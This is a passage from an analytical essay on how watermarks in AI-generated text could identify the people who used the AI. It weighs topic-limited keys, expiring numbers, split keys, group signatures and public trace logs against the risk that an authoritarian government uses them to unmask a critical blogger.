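Providers can also limit who can read a watermark. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a detection key works only on certain topics. The software labels each output with a topic, then combines that topic with a master key to produce the random numbers used to create the watermark. A restricted key can produce those numbers only for the topics it covers, so texts on other topics look unmarked to its holder.

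A fraud squad with such a key could test suspected investment scams but not political blogs. But a post about a minister's embezzlement might be labelled as fraud, and the squad could then test it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop people from misusing a key on texts it is meant to cover. The provider also keeps the master key, which works on everything.

*Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (2024) describes another approach, in which the provider chooses a set of detectors when it generates a text, and only they can read the watermark. A key leaked from an organisation outside the set cannot be used to read it. But the provider has to decide who may investigate a text before it knows whether the text will do harm.

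### Numbers that expire

If a trace has to identify someone, the provider can at least make the link between the text and the account temporary. It can embed a new random number in each answer, record which account received that number, and delete the record after, say, 90 days. If the provider has also deleted the chat, it can then no longer match the number in the text to an account.

New numbers also stop outsiders from linking the blog to the dating profile, because the two no longer share a number. Google does something similar with photographs from its Pixel 10 phones. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) says each picture gets its own signing certificate, so someone checking two pictures can't tell from the certificates that they came from the same phone. The company that issued the certificates can still tell that they did. Microsoft Paint also uses a new number for every request,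 but Microsoft has not said whether or when it deletes the link between the number and the account.

Giving each message a new number makes short messages harder to trace. An investigator can no longer combine the evidence from all the messages in a romance scam, so each message must be long enough for its number to be recovered from it alone. The numbers must also be longer. Numbering 1,000 messages for each of a billion accounts takes 40 bits, compared with 30 bits for numbering only the accounts, and so requires about a third more text. One number for each conversation would be a reasonable compromise, since it would let the investigator combine messages without linking everything a person writes.

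Deletion also protects offenders whom nobody discovers in time. Anthropic found one of its evaluation incidents about seven months after it happened, so a 90-day retention limit would have destroyed the link. Customers also can't check that a provider has deleted anything. Courts can also prevent deletion. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and the order remained in force for about four months.

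### Splitting the power to trace

Another way to prevent misuse is to require several organisations to agree before anyone can identify an account. *Assistive AI for Augmenting Human Decision-making* (2024) describes an earlier identity system that reveals a user's identity only if enough members of a community agree.

Cryptographers can enforce such a rule with a method called secret sharing. To require any three of five organisations to cooperate, they choose a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret key and give each organisation one point on it. Any three points determine the parabola and reveal the key, while two points leave every possible key equally likely.

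The provider could encrypt the account names in its table of random numbers with such a key. A court, a data protection authority and a press freedom group might each hold a share. The number hidden in the text could stay short, because the encrypted name would be stored in the table. Tracing would take longer, and if too many organisations lost their shares or refused every request, nobody could be traced.

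*Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (2026) examines a related requirement, that extracting a user's number should take both the text and the detector's secret data. Different organisations could hold the text and the data. But anyone can read published text, so in the blogger's case only keeping the data secret would offer any protection.

China has built a system that identifies AI agents, rather than marking text, and divides the identifying information between two government agencies. According to He and colleagues, the Ministry of Public Security holds a person's verified identity, and the State Information Center holds the record of which agent belongs to which pseudonym. The companies that deal with the agent see neither. An investigator has to get the pseudonym from the State Information Center and then the name from the ministry.

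One of the paper's authors works at the State Information Center. The paper predates the planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, so it has no results from real use. He et al. acknowledge that the system's main weakness is that the separation is procedural rather than cryptographic, so a state that compels both agencies can identify anyone. They reply that this would at least leave records at two agencies.

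Splitting the link between an output and an account among several organisations works only if nobody already has the whole link. A chatbot's provider knows which account it is answering, so it could keep its own copy of the link and trace outputs without the other organisations.

### Customers whom the provider cannot name

To prevent this, the provider must not know who its customers are. Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst proposed in 1991, let a member of a group sign a message without revealing which member it was. A designated "opener" can identify the signer if necessary. For a chatbot, this could work as follows:

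1. An independent office checks the customer's passport and issues a secret digital credential.
2. With each request, the customer's software sends a proof that it holds a valid credential. It also sends the customer's membership number, encrypted so that only the opener can read it, and proves that this number is genuine.
3. The provider checks both proofs and learns only that some verified member sent the request. It puts a random number in the text and stores it with the encrypted membership number.
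4. If a court orders a trace, the provider hands over the encrypted membership number and the opener decrypts it.

The signature itself would not fit in a chat message. A short group signature has about 1,500 bits, which would take more than 8,000 tokens to encode at the rate Guo and colleagues achieved, 36 bits per 200 tokens.

Customers would also have to pay anonymously and hide their internet addresses, and they might still identify themselves in their prompts. The provider would lose much of the evidence it now uses to link fake accounts, such as the shared payment methods that connected DeepSeek's. The opener would become an obvious target for hackers and governments. Splitting its key among several organisations would reduce that risk but slow tracing.

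No major AI provider has announced such a system. The closest working example for media files is a pair of prototypes by Paquin. One uses a signature that reveals only selected facts, such as that a photographer belongs to a certain news agency. The other hides the identifying parts of an ordinary certificate while proving that the certificate is valid. Neither has an opener, so even the agency could not identify the photographer. That protects the photographer from a hostile government, but would also protect someone who used the system to sign a fake. Today's software for checking Content Credentials supports neither method.

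### A public record of every trace

Misuse of a tracing system is hard to notice because most people never learn they were traced. One remedy is to make investigators add an entry to a public log before they can get a name. Each entry would give the date, the authority, the type of crime and a short numerical summary of the text that does not reveal its contents. If the holders of a split key refused to act without an entry, investigators could not bypass the log.

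Companies that issue website certificates already record them in public logs, whose mathematical structure exposes any later change. No AI provider has announced such a log for traces. OpenAI publishes the total number of government requests it receives, but outsiders cannot tell from a total whether any particular request was proper.

An entry in a public log could warn a suspect, so the log would have to leave out some details at first. It would also record abuse without preventing it. Even so, such a log would have let journalists see much earlier that police were using the printer dots for more than tracing counterfeit banknotes.

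### What if the court serves the government?

All these safeguards rely on the assumption that investigators who follow the rules deserve an answer. In a country where criticising a minister is a crime, the police can get a valid court order for the name of a blogger who does so, and the system would handle it like an order for a scammer's name. The design of a system determines how hard it is to identify someone, but the country's law determines what justifies it, a distinction similar to one made by He et al.

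C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, a document about the possible harms of Content Credentials, notes that some governments already use laws against false news to suppress dissent, including laws that make journalists register their identity. WITNESS adds that a government could require journalists to put their registered identity in Content Credentials without any change to the C2PA standard.

The table shows how far each design has got and what such a government would have to do to find the blogger.

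| Design | Status for AI outputs | What the government would need |
|---|---|---|
| Mark without a number | In use by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | The provider's chat records, if they still exist |
| Key for certain topics | Prototype for marks without a number | The chat records, since the mark names nobody |
| Number that expires | New numbers in use in Paint, with no announced deletion date | An order before the deletion, or an order not to delete |
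| Split power to trace | Built for AI agents in China, but not for marks in text | Control over enough of the organisations |
| Group signature | Borrowed from cryptography, with related prototypes for media files | Control over the opener |
| Public log | Borrowed from web security | Willingness to act openly, or a law that allows secret entries |

If a government can compel everyone involved, the blogger is reliably protected only when the information needed to trace the post doesn't exist. A mark without a number and an expired link both help, as long as the chats are gone too. But then a victim with a legitimate claim can't trace the source of an output either. A government could also order providers to start keeping records, which would expose the blogger's next post but not the earlier ones.

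Splitting a key among organisations in several countries would offer more protection than splitting it between two agencies of one state. If three of five organisations must agree and no government controls more than two, no government can trace anyone on its own. But the police investigating the scam would also need foreign help, even if the scammer lived in the victim's city.

A mark would matter most to a government with no authority over the provider, since other governments can already demand the provider's records. If the blogger uses a foreign company that refuses to cooperate, the ministry can't search the company's chats. But if police around the world had software that could read account numbers, as they once had BITMAP, the ministry could compare the account number in the blog with those in text its staff had published under their own names. One match would be enough to find the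 blogger without the company's help.
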